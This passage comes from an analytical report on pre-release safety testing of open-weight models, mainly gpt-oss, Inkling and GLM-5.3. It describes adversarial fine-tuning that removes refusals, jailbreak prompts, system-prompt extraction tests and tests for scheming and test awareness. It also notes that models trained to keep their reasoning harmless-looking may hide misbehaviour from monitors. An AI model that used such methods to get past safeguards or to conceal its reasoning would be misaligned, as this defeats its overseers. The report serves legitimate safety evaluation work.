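OpenAI asked more of open developers only in some respects. It thought the form of release should affect how a developer tests a model, but it wanted anyone who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, open or closed, to assess it for catastrophic risks before release. It would have exempted much cheaper models, since an assessment could use up a large part of their budget. OpenAI's advice concerned assessment and safeguards rather than publishing the results. If a model turned out to be severely dangerous, it suggested warning the operators of critical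 infrastructure before a wide release, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the maker has fixed it.

### The delay in July 2025

OpenAI planned to release its open model in mid-July 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman announced on 12 July that the team needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He gave no new date. Aidan Clark, one of the company's heads of research, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning retired from service.

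The weights came out about three weeks later than planned. Altman did not say which areas worried the team, so outsiders cannot judge what the extra time achieved. But Clark's remark shows that people at OpenAI connected the delay with irreversibility. Meta had not publicly made that connection when it held back a Llama 2 model for more testing.

### Two additional questions

OpenAI released the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) alongside the weights. In the introduction, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or to cause harm, and that it could not then add mitigations or revoke access. Meta had not acknowledged this in its main Llama documents.

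OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b as it would test a closed model. Its safety policy covers dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The standard version fell below "High" in all three. OpenAI then asked two more questions because the weights would be public.

1. Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?
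2. Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

The answer to the first question had to be no, because the server-side safeguards OpenAI had just launched with ChatGPT agent would not protect downloaded weights.

The second question is about marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who ran the tests, say they gave it more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because they would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. Although developers usually cite marginal risk as a reason to worry less about a release, asking about it in addition to the first question can make the assessment stricter. A model might stay below "High" and still be much more useful to an attacker than anything else available to download. OpenAI did not say what it would have done in that case.

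### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could retrain it substantially. Zhang later asked developers to write this kind of description, although this one leaves out how long the attacker has and how many people are involved.

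The researchers then did what such an attacker might do. They gave one version of gpt-oss-120b further training that rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and its refusals fell to almost zero while its general abilities held up. They also trained the model on specialised material and web searching for biology, and on puzzles from hacking competitions for cybersecurity. OpenAI kept all of these versions private and published only an outline of the method, judging that the benefit of openness outweighed the little help the outline could give an attacker.

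The researchers compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They did not modify these models, though OpenAI notes that it used jailbreak prompts, which trick a model into answering, when the models refused. They also compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below "High". For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from it through clever prompting or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts.

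### The biology results

Models took four main biology tests. In the first, they wrote long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. The second was a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which scientists learn from colleagues or at the bench and seldom write down. In the other two, models had to explain why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong. ProtocolQA used published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench used procedures that scientists supplied from their own work and that were not available online.

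The table gives the scores Wallace and colleagues report, in per cent. The retrained gpt-oss and o3 could search the web, unlike the three rival open models.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b as released | gpt-oss-120b after biology training | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | about 20 |
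| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 36.4 |

The released model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give any. It scored 62.5 after the researchers removed its refusals, before they gave it web access or any biology training. Everything they did afterwards added only nine points. A developer that measured only refusals would have reported a perfect result and missed nearly all of the model's underlying ability.

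Expert scores are hard to compare across the tests. The 80 on tacit knowledge is the score of the answers that experts chose most often, well above the 63 that OpenAI gives for an expert at the 80th percentile. The 36.4 on TroubleshootingBench is the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI describes the 54 on ProtocolQA as a consensus score in the card, which gives 42 for the median expert, but as the 80th-percentile score in the paper.

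The retrained model fell well short on both laboratory tests under any of these definitions. It had much of the knowledge that can be written down, but it was poor at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached "High" even after this training.

The retrained model also trailed o3 on all four tests in the table. In their text, Wallace and colleagues give it a one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge, but their chart and the model card show o3 ahead, a difference too small to matter much.

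SecureBio ran separate tests on pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare specialist knowledge. According to Wallace and colleagues, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web search. OpenAI gives a more cautious summary in the model card, which also covers design tasks and manual attacks, and reports that the model remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

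### Whether the release advanced open models

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Two of the four tests clearly support this. Qwen 3 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 scored higher than the retrained gpt-oss on the long-answer test, and Kimi K2 was only about a point behind it on the tacit knowledge test. On a third test, ProtocolQA, the retrained model led DeepSeek R1 by 4.4 points.

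The exception is TroubleshootingBench, on which the retrained model beat the best rival by 7.3 points, a lead Wallace and colleagues found statistically significant. The test has 52 questions, so the lead is about four more correct answers, a small advance. But every model fell short of the experts on only two tests, including this one, so progress here may matter more than progress on a test that models already do well on. The released gpt-oss also beat its rivals on this test, so the lead did not depend on hostile training.

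The result also depended on when OpenAI ran its tests. At first, its main comparison was DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through testing, and OpenAI added them to its own comparisons, but they were too late for SecureBio to include. The retrained gpt-oss model beat DeepSeek R1 on three of the four tests, by about four to seven points. Adding the two newer models reduced its lead on tacit knowledge from 7 points to 1.1. If OpenAI had finished testing before they came out, it would have had a weaker case that the release added little.

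### The cybersecurity results

Hostile training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a program or system to find hidden text, and held back the professional-level puzzles for the final test. On that test, the retrained model scored within 3 percentage points of o3. It did slightly better than the released version, but the difference could have been due to chance.

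OpenAI also built five small simulated networks in which a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack. Every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI's two accounts differ on the results with hints, as the card reports no successes but Wallace and colleagues suggest there were some.

The researchers think the extra training had little to unlock. The released model had never refused in these tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. Web search rarely helped either. The retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with hacking. For example, the model wasted time on slow commands or gave up on a promising approach too soon.

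An attacker can also try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone looking for flaws in open-source code on a private computer could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would risk being noticed. Attackers with downloaded weights can try as often as their hardware allows, which is a good reason for a report to give results for repeated attempts as well as single ones.

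### Halving the biology data

To limit what gpt-oss learned, OpenAI had also removed harmful documents from its training data, especially those on hazardous biology, using filters built for GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training and gave both models the biology tests. If the filtering and cuts had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse, but the two models performed about equally well.

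This is the result behind Casper and colleagues' remark that filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss. It is weaker evidence against filtering than it sounds, because half of a dataset may still contain the important facts many times over. O'Brien and colleagues had much more success when, in the strictest version of their experiment, they removed every document their filter flagged. Their models were otherwise alike, while OpenAI's differed in more than their biology data. OpenAI's comparison shows that a developer should not count on halving the data, but it does not show what a thorough removal would have done.

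Wallace and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because if the missing data made so little difference, an attacker may gain little by putting it back. They also admit they might be wrong. Many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and the researchers list training on the removed documents among the things that might have raised the model's scores further. OpenAI knew which documents it had removed, so it was better placed than anyone else to try that training before release.

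### The outside reviewers

Before running the final tests, OpenAI showed its method to three outside reviewers: SecureBio; METR, a research organisation that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied hacking by AI models. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. According to OpenAI, they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

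OpenAI changed its tests in response to some of the advice. It added training material on faulty laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and introduced a troubleshooting test whose questions the models could not have seen in training. It also began to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by inability. Without that distinction, readers could not interpret a low score, a problem that also affected Meta's Llama 3 studies.

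OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons in the model card. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for "High" because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. Another was to use a stronger way of running the model on every test, but after partial trials OpenAI expected this to make little difference.

The third concerned attackers who use two models together, asking a closed model first and the open one whenever the closed one refuses. OpenAI decided against measuring this because closed models already answered most of its test questions, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is a fair objection to the proposed measurement, but it leaves an important part of the marginal risk unexamined, because an open model could help an attacker a great deal by answering the few questions that a stronger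 closed model won't.

### METR's account of the review

METR (2025) published its own account on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release. It had made 17 of the recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17, while METR's table adds up to 8. The difference probably comes from one urgent recommendation, a request for clear criteria for "High", which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR counts as only partly addressed. METR considers the other five urgent recommendations implemented.

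OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, proposed additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments only after receiving the advice, so the test results and transcripts it initially shared came from a retrained o4-mini. The reviewers improved the method before release but did not confirm its results for gpt-oss at that stage.

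A limit of 14 business days makes sense for a company planning a launch, but it ruled out slower work, such as new studies with human participants or collecting a large amount of new expert data. A developer that takes irreversibility seriously has reason to ask for suggestions that would take longer, even if it then decides not to wait for them.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. It made one material change at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to how the discussion of the criteria for "High" differed between an earlier draft of the paper and the published version. METR says its conclusions stayed the same. Readers can still see the request and METR's complaint, but they lose a detail about the point on which METR and OpenAI disagreed.

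### The unpublished criteria for "High"

METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding when a model is "High". OpenAI defines the level in words (for biology, it means giving novices meaningful help), but METR could not find which test results would meet that definition, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement that also considers likely attackers and available safeguards. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

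The criteria matter because o3 was already close to the "High" threshold. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. The argument that gpt-oss is safe because it is no better than o3 therefore depends on the judgement that o3 itself is below "High".

The missing criteria probably did not affect the outcome here. The retrained model did so much worse than the experts on both laboratory tests that any criterion requiring expert-level troubleshooting would have put it below "High". But if a model came within a few points of the experts, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had applied its rule or adjusted it.

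METR would like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same for each new model. Where new tests make this difficult, it suggests that developers regularly publish updated thresholds, or show them to outside reviewers, before running any test that depends on them. Showing them in confidence would have had little downside for OpenAI, since METR was already bound by a nondisclosure agreement.

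### What the tests left out

OpenAI did not give the rival open models the hostile training it gave gpt-oss, so, as Wallace and colleagues point out, its results underestimate what an attacker could get from those models. This makes the test of whether gpt-oss adds to the danger stricter, because it compares gpt-oss at its worst with the others as released. But it also leaves a serious gap in any estimate of the total danger from open models. If similar training would have raised the scores of Qwen 3 Thinking or Kimi K2 by 5 or 10 points, the total risk was already higher than OpenAI's figures suggest, and those models could not be recalled either.

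The comparison also rests on test scores. Wallace and colleagues did not measure how easily people can run and fine-tune each model, and they accept that models may differ in this. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. An attacker with limited equipment might prefer it to a slightly more capable model that needs several processors.

OpenAI retrained only the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b. This is reasonable for biology, since the smaller model has less knowledge and the larger one should set an upper limit. The choice is less certain for cybersecurity. On a test of fixing real software faults, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7%, compared with 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model also runs on computers with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, so far more people can experiment with it.

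OpenAI tested the released model for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, but did not try to increase this ability through adversarial fine-tuning. To reach "High" in this category, a model would have to help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Wallace and colleagues thought that gpt-oss was far below this threshold and that a little more training would hardly help, because the model had already been trained extensively on software and research problems. The released model's scores made the decision to skip this fine-tuning defensible in August 2025, but the same decision would need a new justification for any stronger model.

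A more worrying exclusion, according to METR, is that OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to consider people with more resources than its imagined attacker, who had a budget of around a million dollars. If a biotechnology company retrained gpt-oss on a large scale for legitimate research and published the result, others could download a model with dangerous abilities that they could not have produced themselves. METR says this scenario would have been out of scope, although it closely resembles the danger that Tse and colleagues warned of.

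### Weaknesses left to other developers

OpenAI called its document a model card rather than a system card because other companies would build gpt-oss into their own products and choose their own protections. The card describes several weaknesses that those companies would have to address.

The most important result concerns conflicting instructions. A company that runs a chatbot usually gives the model standing instructions, such as never to reveal a discount code, and the model should follow them even if a customer tells it not to. OpenAI tested this by having users try to extract or override such instructions. gpt-oss-120b kept the instructions secret in 83% of tests, compared with 99% for o4-mini. When users tried to make the models say a forbidden phrase, gpt-oss-120b avoided saying it in 78% of cases, gpt-oss-20b in 64% and o4-mini in 92%. Both gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks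 about as well as o4-mini.

OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand why the models did worse at following instructions. It acknowledged that other developers might be less able to block jailbreaks with standing instructions than OpenAI is with o4-mini, but said these developers could fine-tune the models to make them more robust. That is feasible for a large software company but probably not for a small one. On a hosted service, OpenAI could have corrected the fault for both.

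The gpt-oss models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI chose not to train this text to look harmless, because its research had found that a model trained that way may learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The reasoning can therefore contain false or unsafe material, and OpenAI advised developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users. The models are also unreliable about facts. On a test of short factual questions without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% and gpt-oss-20b to 91%, compared with 75% for o4-mini.

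These readers could read the card before building anything, so publishing it on the day of release was early enough for them. But publishing the weaknesses did not fix them, and OpenAI had found the problem with instructions before it irreversibly released the weights. It did not say why it released the models without fixing the problem first. It may have considered the fault tolerable because the models were well below "High" and a careful developer could work around it. That would be reasonable, but a report meant to justify an irreversible release should say so.

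### Later open-weight models

OpenAI has since published further open weights, including the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which help developers detect unsafe content. OpenAI reports that they perform as well as the original gpt-oss models on a knowledge test in 14 languages. OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning tests in August 2025 were careful, but they do not establish whether it has repeated them for any later open model or made them a regular practice.

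If a new model is a light adaptation of an old one, with no new training in biology or hacking, a developer could reasonably explain in a page or two why the earlier results still apply, rather than repeat all the tests. A more capable model needs new tests and a new set of open models to compare it with, since the comparison changed even within the few weeks of OpenAI's original work.

Wallace and colleagues too warned that small increases could accumulate from one open release to the next, and wrote that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. OpenAI could then no longer justify publication on the ground that hostile training leaves the model below that level. It would have to withhold the weights unless they resisted such training, which nobody yet knows how to achieve reliably, or the outside world had better defences, such as the screening of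 DNA orders that OpenAI had recommended to NTIA in 2024.

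## Safety reporting for Inkling and GLM-5.3 in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a year after gpt-oss, two more companies published large open-weight models and said they had done some of their safety work because anyone would be able to download them. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released Inkling on 15 July and the lighter Inkling-Small on 30 July. It argued that neither added much to the risk from models already in circulation. Z.ai, a Chinese company, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. In November Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, so Z.ai's recommendations can be compared with what it published for its own model.

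### Who tested Inkling

Inkling accepts text, images and audio, and has 975 billion parameters. Thinking Machines wants customers to adapt it and runs a service, Tinker, where they can fine-tune it without downloading anything. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that publishing weights is irreversible and describes how the company tested both models.

Four outside organisations had access to Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI examined how the model treats vulnerable people, including in conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found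 abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open-weight models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

The company also ran its own tests of the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it. For another set of tests, it wrote harmful prompts in 17 languages as text, images and audio, and paired them with harmless prompts that looked similar.

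Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. It reports that these versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss in biology and hacking, a step Thinking Machines does not describe. Removing refusals alone may reveal most of the danger, since it accounted for most of the gain on one of OpenAI's biology tests. But people will choose Inkling because they can train it on their own specialised data, so it would have been useful to know how much such training adds to the danger.

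### What Thinking Machines published on release day

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) was released with the weights. Its short safety section lists the topics tested, mentions outside testers and versions of the model with refusals suppressed, and concludes that Inkling presents no risk of material uplift beyond what open-weight models already offer. It does not name the testers or give scores for weapons or hacking. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, a post on his software blog, called the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

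The card gives scores on two public tests of how models handle harmful requests. On the harmful prompts in one, FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 71.3% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These scores are little evidence that the released weights are safe, since Inkling's developer writes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model.

Thinking Machines named the testers and described the hostile fine-tuning in the later post, which Tse and colleagues date to 31 July, 16 days after the release of Inkling's weights and one day after Inkling-Small's. The company had apparently done the analysis in time and was late only in publishing it. It could have named four organisations in the original card. Someone unconnected with the company has since uploaded a copy of the weights, and that copy's page, *Inkling*, refers readers to a fixed version of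 the original card for safety notes. Those readers may never see any corrections Thinking Machines makes to the card.

When Thinking Machines released Inkling, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company would release the weights of the smaller model, Inkling-Small, after testing. That testing took two more weeks, but the safety section of Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) is almost word for word the same as Inkling's, so readers cannot tell what the testing found.

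Inkling-Small needed its own safety results because it can outperform the larger Inkling. It scored 80.2% on a test of fixing real software faults, compared with 77.6% for Inkling. When compressed, it can run on a single top-end graphics processor, while Inkling needs at least four of them. An attacker with limited equipment would probably choose Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines says it considered whether easier access would make harmful abilities easier to use, but does not explain how it decided.

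### The comparison with existing open models

Thinking Machines mainly judged Inkling by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it added beyond that of open-weight models already in circulation. The general test scores make the company's assessment believable, since they show that someone looking for help with hacking had little reason to wait for Inkling. GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, beat Inkling on every reasoning and coding test in Inkling's model card, in one case by 82.7% to 63.8%.

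The comparison is less convincing for audio. The only open-weight rival with audio scores in the Inkling-Small card is MiMo V2.5, and both Inkling models beat it on all three tests. On one, Inkling scored 56.6%, Inkling-Small 54.9% and MiMo 30.4%. These tests measure ordinary understanding of speech and sound, not harm, but they suggest that Inkling offered audio abilities that open models had lacked. Thinking Machines reports that its own tests with harmful audio gave results similar to those of other open-weight models, but it doesn't name the models or give the scores.

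Even a short report should include the comparison it relies on. Thinking Machines had run the dangerous-capability tests on its own models and evidently had results for other models to compare them with. A table of perhaps ten numbers would have let readers check the conclusion. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### GLM-5.3's unexpected skill at hacking

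Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from later training. In its developer guide, *GLM-5.3*, the company says it added exercises in finding software vulnerabilities and expected the model to improve at this, but was surprised by how quickly the ability kept growing. The model began to plan whole attacks, in which one step prepares for the next.

The table shows Z.ai's own results. Mythos 5 is the Anthropic model that only selected partners could use.

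| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Exploiting real vulnerabilities (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploitation tasks completed in six hours (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai adjusted the time limits in the last test for each model's speed. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight rival, completed 70 tasks under the same limit, so GLM-5.3 was well ahead of it at turning a vulnerability into a working attack, though still far behind the best closed models. Z.ai could not argue, as Thinking Machines had, that people could already download a model just as dangerous.

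The results also show why testers should retrain a model before its weights are released. After GLM-5.2 was public, Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score by training the same base model further. A report based only on tests of GLM-5.2 as released would have badly underestimated what it could do after a capable organisation retrained it. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computing power, but some governments do. Further training, by Z.ai or someone else, could also raise GLM-5.3's scores.

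### The order of access to GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, which quotes Wagner, also reports that Z.ai let only vetted security partners use sensitive features for exploiting vulnerabilities.

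Tse and colleagues write that vetted partners first evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then wider access and the hosted service followed, and Z.ai published the weights last. They do not say when the partners began. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai's coding products offered the model from 14 August. If so, any period when only the partners had access came before the announcement.

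The Hugging Face record for *GLM-5.3* shows that Z.ai created the page for the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement. Such a page can be private at first, so the weights may have come out a few days later. By 2 September people had downloaded them 94,403 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

Z.ai's documents contain much more about the model's abilities than about its safety. The developer guide for the hosted service gives the hacking scores and describes vulnerabilities the company had found, but it has no results on refusals, weapons or hostile retraining. The model card that came with the weights, also titled *GLM-5.3*, describes in detail how Z.ai ran its benchmarks and stopped the model from cheating, but it has no safety section. Z.ai's *Transparency* page lists only summaries of the content used for training. None of these documents reports what the company learned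 from its safety evaluation during the delay.

Z.ai said on X that it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate defensive testing. One user's complaint on Hugging Face, titled *More refusals than 5.2*, is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it, because the user thought the model had learned its refusals from Claude's answers.

Z.ai kept a little control over GLM-5.3 through its licence. Certain large businesses that host the model for others must pass a Z.ai security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. This condition doesn't apply to people who run the model privately, or to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai released under the standard MIT licence. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as GLM-5.3.

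### What staged release can teach, and where it stops

A developer that gives access in stages can learn from each stage while it can still stop. OpenAI did this over nine months with GPT-2, and Thinking Machines suggests a more elaborate version. Defenders would get hosted access first so they could fix their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine the weights. The general public would have monitored access before anyone could download the model.

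Hosted fine-tuning is probably the most informative of these for a developer considering open weights. Customers can change the model's behaviour with their own data, much as they could after downloading it, while the company monitors their use and can revoke their access. Thinking Machines admits that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than an ordinary hosted service. It released Inkling on Tinker and Hugging Face on the same day, without a public stage of hosted fine-tuning first, but Inkling was also a much less worrying model than GLM-5.3.

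How much testers can learn from a stage depends on its length. Suppose a model has a serious fault that testers would take six weeks to find on average, and that they are equally likely to find it in any week if they haven't already. The chance that they find it within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/6), which is only 28% after two weeks and passes 50% shortly after four. The six-week figure is invented, but finding nothing in two weeks is weak evidence against any fault that takes skilled people more than a few weeks to find.

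Releasing a model in stages can also give defenders a head start. Working with several Chinese security teams, Z.ai had used its models to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity. It set up a public ledger to track them. According to My Big Plunge, Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 when it announced GLM-5.3 and was still notifying the projects affected by the rest. Two weeks is very little time for the maintainers of so many projects to confirm each problem, write a fix and get users to install it. Attackers could use the same model to look for any vulnerability still open when the weights came out. Some of this danger already existed, since the work began with GLM-5.2.

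Staged release stops helping once the developer publishes the weights. Z.ai could restrict exploitation features to its partners on its own service, but not on copies run elsewhere. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes these restrictions as temporary guardrails and contrasts them with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks without trouble on a hosted service may show that its safeguards work, but that is little evidence of how the model would behave without them.

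The developer also has to be willing to stop the release. If it announces a date for the weights at the outset, staged release can become a fixed delay, whatever the testers find. Thinking Machines concedes that it has not settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage or halt it, and has promised a fuller framework with stop conditions. Publishing those conditions before the first stage begins would be best, when the developer doesn't yet know how its model will perform.

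### The case for lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues adapted their framework from a general one by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The general framework has "red lines" (outcomes nobody should accept) and "yellow lines" (early warnings that a developer needs stronger safeguards). Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a line at a lower capability level than a closed one.

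They look at four things together:

- the setting in which people use the model
- who might cause harm with it
- what the model makes possible
- how well society can withstand the damage

Publishing the weights makes the first two worse even if the model stays the same, because the developer no longer controls who uses it or where. Potential attackers range from ordinary users who copy a published jailbreak to organisations with resources like the developer's.

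The third item changes too, because the developer has to judge the model as it would be after hostile retraining. The developer could mistakenly count the effect of that retraining twice. Suppose a policy limits closed models to a score of 60 on some test, and hostile retraining usually adds 10 points. An open-weight developer could apply a limit of 50 to the model as released, or retrain it and apply the limit of 60. Applying the limit of 50 to the retrained model would count the same 10 points twice.

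There is still a reason to set the limit for the retrained model somewhat below 60. More people will have the weights, and the developer can't withdraw them if something goes wrong. Better testing doesn't remove the need for this part of the reduction, because the release would still be irreversible.

The case for lower thresholds weakens if closed models are also poorly protected. Tse and colleagues also think that open weights can help defenders, and that thresholds might rise over time if the community becomes good at finding and fixing problems. It is harder to judge how well society can cope with open weights than with a service, because people everywhere, including in countries with weak defences, can download the model at once. The framework does not settle whose preparedness should count.

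Tse and colleagues also do not say how much lower the thresholds should be. They ask for an overall judgement, which is understandable given how little anyone knows about the right number. But relying on judgement leaves the framework open to the complaint METR made about OpenAI's unpublished criteria for "High".

### From analysis to a decision

Under the framework, a developer should carry out two kinds of analysis before releasing the weights, one of which is a worst-case analysis of what an attacker could do by modifying the model. Tse and colleagues say that testing the model after hostile fine-tuning is necessary, and they want auditors to have full access to the weights. They also ask developers to check whether safeguards survive other changes, such as compressing the model, merging it with another or using its answers to train a new one.

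Marginal analysis compares the model with existing tools and closed models to determine how much scrutiny the release needs. A model that exceeds the most capable closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified evaluation. After a major change, such as a change in training methods or in the form of release, the developer should retest whatever the change affects. Z.ai made both kinds of change with GLM-5.3, expanding the training and then moving the model from a hosted service to open weights.

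The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, restrict access, or host the model while deciding |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release |

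The rules for open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The developer of a closed model could handle a yellow rating with identity checks, filters and monitoring, but none of these would work once the weights were published. The framework is vague about how a staged release in this zone may end. On a sensible reading, a yellow model must become green before anyone can download it. That could happen because testers find it less dangerous than feared, the developer changes it, or society gets better defences, but not just because two weeks have passed.

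Tse and colleagues also want developers to state wider uncertainty when they estimate the remaining risk from open weights. Tests of how well safety training survives tampering can mislead reviewers. In one study they cite, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. A single confident rating such as "low risk" hides this uncertainty. A developer could instead give a range, say what it depends on, and consider the upper end when deciding whether to release the weights.

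### GLM-5.3 under Z.ai's own recommendations

The framework calls for detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data alongside the weights. In the governance chapter, Tse and colleagues add three disclosures for models that reason at length before answering: whether this reasoning is switched on, whether safety monitoring covers all of it or only the final answer, and what risk remains despite the monitoring. They ask for these because such a model could form a harmful plan and still give an innocent-looking answer. With open weights, the developer can describe only its own monitoring, because other companies running the model will choose their own.

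The table compares these recommendations with the developer guide, model card and transparency page for GLM-5.3.

| Recommendation | What Z.ai's three documents contain |
|---|---|
| Comparison with existing models | Named rivals and scores for hacking, nothing for biology or chemistry |
| Tests after hostile fine-tuning | No results |
| Estimate of remaining risk, with its uncertainty | None |
| Whether extended reasoning is on | Yes, users cannot turn it off |
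| How the developer monitors the reasoning | No information |
| Detailed documentation with the weights | Detailed on performance, silent on safety |

The framework appeared more than two months after the release, so Z.ai could not have followed it exactly. The company may have done more testing than these documents show. But hostile fine-tuning was already known by August 2026. OpenAI had published its method a year earlier, and Thinking Machines had described its own version two weeks before Z.ai's announcement.

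The missing results are less serious for hacking than for biology. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so its hacking scores reflect some of the specialised training an attacker would want. Readers have no comparable evidence about weapons, so they cannot tell whether the model knows little about dangerous biology or merely refuses to discuss it.

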